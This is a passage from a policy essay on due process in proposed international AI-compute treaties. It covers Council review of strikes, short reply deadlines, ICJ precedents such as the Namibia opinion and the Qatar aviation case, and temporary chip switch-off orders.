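Under Article XII.9, the Council reviews every Protective Action, even if the attacked country does not complain. This matters most to non-parties, which have no right to complain under Article XI. The Council examines whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it finds that the attacker broke these conditions, it can impose any penalty in Article XI.3, including surrender of the attacker's own AI hardware.

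However, the review comes after the attack, when the warehouse may already be destroyed. The article sets no deadline for the review and does not require the attacker to pay compensation. A Council member can also block any finding against itself.

The ISIA draft also usefully requires its Council to report each review to the Conference of the Parties. The Conference cannot overturn the result, but if the Council excused an unjustified attack, it would have to report that decision to every member.

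### Why are the deadlines so short?

Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days in the hope that parties would wait for a ruling before attacking. On this view, fast rulings protect the accused state, because a frightened neighbour might bomb the warehouse in the first week if the Council took six months to decide whether it was dangerous. Scher and colleagues add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

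The commentary to the ISIA draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, says the draft cut the Convention's ten days to five because digital developments spread so quickly. It suggests that even five days might be too long.

The first reason is much stronger than the second. The table applies the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for 16 H100s to larger clusters and compares them with the agreement's training limit of 10^24 FLOP.

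| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Share of 10^24 after 5 days | Share of 10^24 after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 200 H100s | 59 days | 9% | 17% |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 430% | 850% |

Another five days would make little difference for the warehouse with 200 chips, because the company would still be far below the limit. A secret project with 10,000 chips would pass the limit on the second day, so neither deadline would stop it. The length of the reply period alone affects safety only for clusters between these sizes. How soon inspectors can confirm that the chips are off matters far more.

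A short deadline also increases the risk of a wrong decision. The government in the example would need time to find out who owned the chips. If it replied in five days with a wrong guess, its accusers would treat the error as concealment.

### Can a court overturn the decision?

A state that thinks an organ has punished it unlawfully might turn to the International Court of Justice. The court can issue a non-binding advisory opinion on request, or judge a dispute between states if a treaty or the states themselves give it the power.

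The best-known advisory opinion on this question is the 1971 opinion on Namibia. The UN General Assembly had ended South Africa's right to govern Namibia in 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence there illegal. The Council then asked the court what legal consequences followed for other states, and South Africa argued that the UN's decisions were invalid.

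The court replied that it had no power of judicial review or appeal over the UN organs concerned. It considered South Africa's objections anyway, because it could hardly explain the consequences of the organs' decisions without asking whether those decisions were valid. It rejected the objections, and presumed that a resolution was valid if the organ had passed it under its own rules. A suspended state could therefore get a court to consider its arguments, but it would start at a disadvantage.

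Some of South Africa's objections were procedural. It argued that the Council should have invited it to the discussion before requesting the opinion, and that members with a stake in the dispute should have abstained. The UN Charter requires both in a "dispute", but the court answered that the Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation" and that South Africa had not objected at the time. To guarantee a hearing and recusal, an AI agency would have to attach these rights to the penalty, so that members could not avoid them by calling the case something else.

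At the OPCW and the IAEA, only the political organs can request an advisory opinion, not the accused state. A majority that has just suspended a state has little reason to ask a court to review that decision.

The IAEA Statute also has a compulsory dispute clause, which a suspended state could use to sue other members at the International Court of Justice. *Article XIV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker, because a dispute goes to the court only if both sides agree. The article also leaves the Convention's rules on sanctions unaffected, so a pending dispute would not delay a suspension.

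Both AI drafts model the Council's role in settling disputes on Article XIV, according to their commentaries. The commentaries also note that Article XIV encourages members to refer cases to the court, but neither draft mentions the court in its articles.

### What does the aviation case add?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gives states a much better route to the court. Under its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, its Council of governments can decide disputes between members. A party to the dispute may not vote, and the losing side can appeal to the court. In most kinds of case, an appeal puts the Council's decision on hold. If a state is found in default, the plenary must suspend that state's vote.

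In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut ties with Qatar and closed their airspace to its aircraft. Qatar complained to the ICAO Council. The four governments objected that the Council had no jurisdiction because the real dispute was about Qatar's wider conduct, including its alleged support for terrorism. The Council rejected their objections in June 2018 by secret ballot, without giving reasons. They appealed to the International Court of Justice, whose *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020) describes the case. Three of them brought a parallel appeal under a separate treaty on air transit.

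The court dismissed both appeals. The four governments had argued that it would be improper for a judicial body to hear a case that reached so far beyond aviation. In one judgment, the International Court of Justice (2020) observed that "judicial propriety" is a hard standard to apply to the Council, whose members are governments, not judges. It added that the Council could consider issues outside aviation without damaging its role in settling disputes.

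The governments also complained about due process, and the International Court of Justice (2020) rejected this complaint too in the parallel judgment. The objections raised "objective questions of law", which the court could answer itself, so it mattered little how the Council had reached its answer. The court also found that the Council's procedures had not prejudiced "in any fundamental way the requirements of a just procedure".

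This reasoning would be a weaker defense for a council that skipped procedural steps when deciding disputed facts. A court in The Hague can decide what a treaty means, but it cannot easily establish what was in a warehouse two years earlier. If the accused state never saw the evidence or never had a chance to answer it, the unfairness might well be fundamental. The judgments do not settle that point, because the appeals concerned only preliminary objections.

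Courts can be slow. The Namibia opinion took about eleven months. The aviation appeals took two years and decided only that the Council could hear Qatar's complaint. The four governments reopened their airspace in January 2021, before the Council had ruled on the complaint itself. A country that had lost its data centres could not wait that long, nor could members who feared it was building superintelligence.

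### Which protections would cost little time?

Several of the missing protections would not delay a decision. The drafters could state which violations justify the loss of hardware and reserve that penalty for the gravest. They could require the Council to give written reasons and to list what a punished state must do to get its chips back. They could also copy the Convention's rule on charging an abusive accuser for the inspection. Recusal would not cause delay either, but it would work only once the MIRI agreement's Council had more than two members.

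Sharing evidence is quick too, but it could expose an informant or an intercepted phone call. The Council could at least give the accused state the location, the date and the alleged number of chips. A government that does not know which building to search cannot give a useful answer in five days, or even ten.

Time to correct a violation, a full hearing and a plenary vote take days or weeks. The Council could reduce the danger of waiting by ordering inspectors to switch off and seal the suspect chips first. With the chips off, ten more days for a reply would add nothing to the computation in the table above. In the warehouse example, the company would lose the use of its 200 chips while the government investigated, but it would still own them. If the chips last four years, a month without them would cost the company roughly $130,000 of their $6 million value.

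An order of this kind needs an end date, or it could become a permanent penalty without a trial. In both AI drafts, the Director-General's emergency changes to the training limits lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. Neither draft applies this rule to penalties or requires a plenary to confirm anything.

Extending the rule to penalties would be a modest step. The Council could order the chips switched off for thirty days, and the order would then lapse unless two-thirds of the plenary confirmed it. Thirty days is enough time to hold a vote, since the OPCW must convene a special session of its Conference within that period. The ISIA draft already has a Conference that can meet in special session. The MIRI agreement would need to create one, or let the order lapse unless both founders renewed it. Even requiring the founders to renew the order would help the accused state,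 because a deadlock between them would end the penalty instead of prolonging it.

A guilty state's allies might block confirmation of the order by voting no. To limit the damage, when the order lapsed the chips could move to a declared facility where inspectors would keep monitoring them. The Council would also need a rule against reissuing the same order on the thirty-first day without new evidence.

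Powerful governments may resist giving a plenary this role. During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States opposed letting OPCW members vote on whether a state was complying, according to Dorn and Scott (2000). The final text still gave the OPCW's plenary the power to review compliance, and the United States joined. It might be harder to persuade when the vote could affect its own data centres.

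A switch-off order would also do little in a case about research. If the neighbour alleged that five scientists had found a much cheaper way to train a model, the Council would have no warehouse to seal. It could order the scientists to stop work for thirty days, but inspectors would struggle to check that they had stopped.
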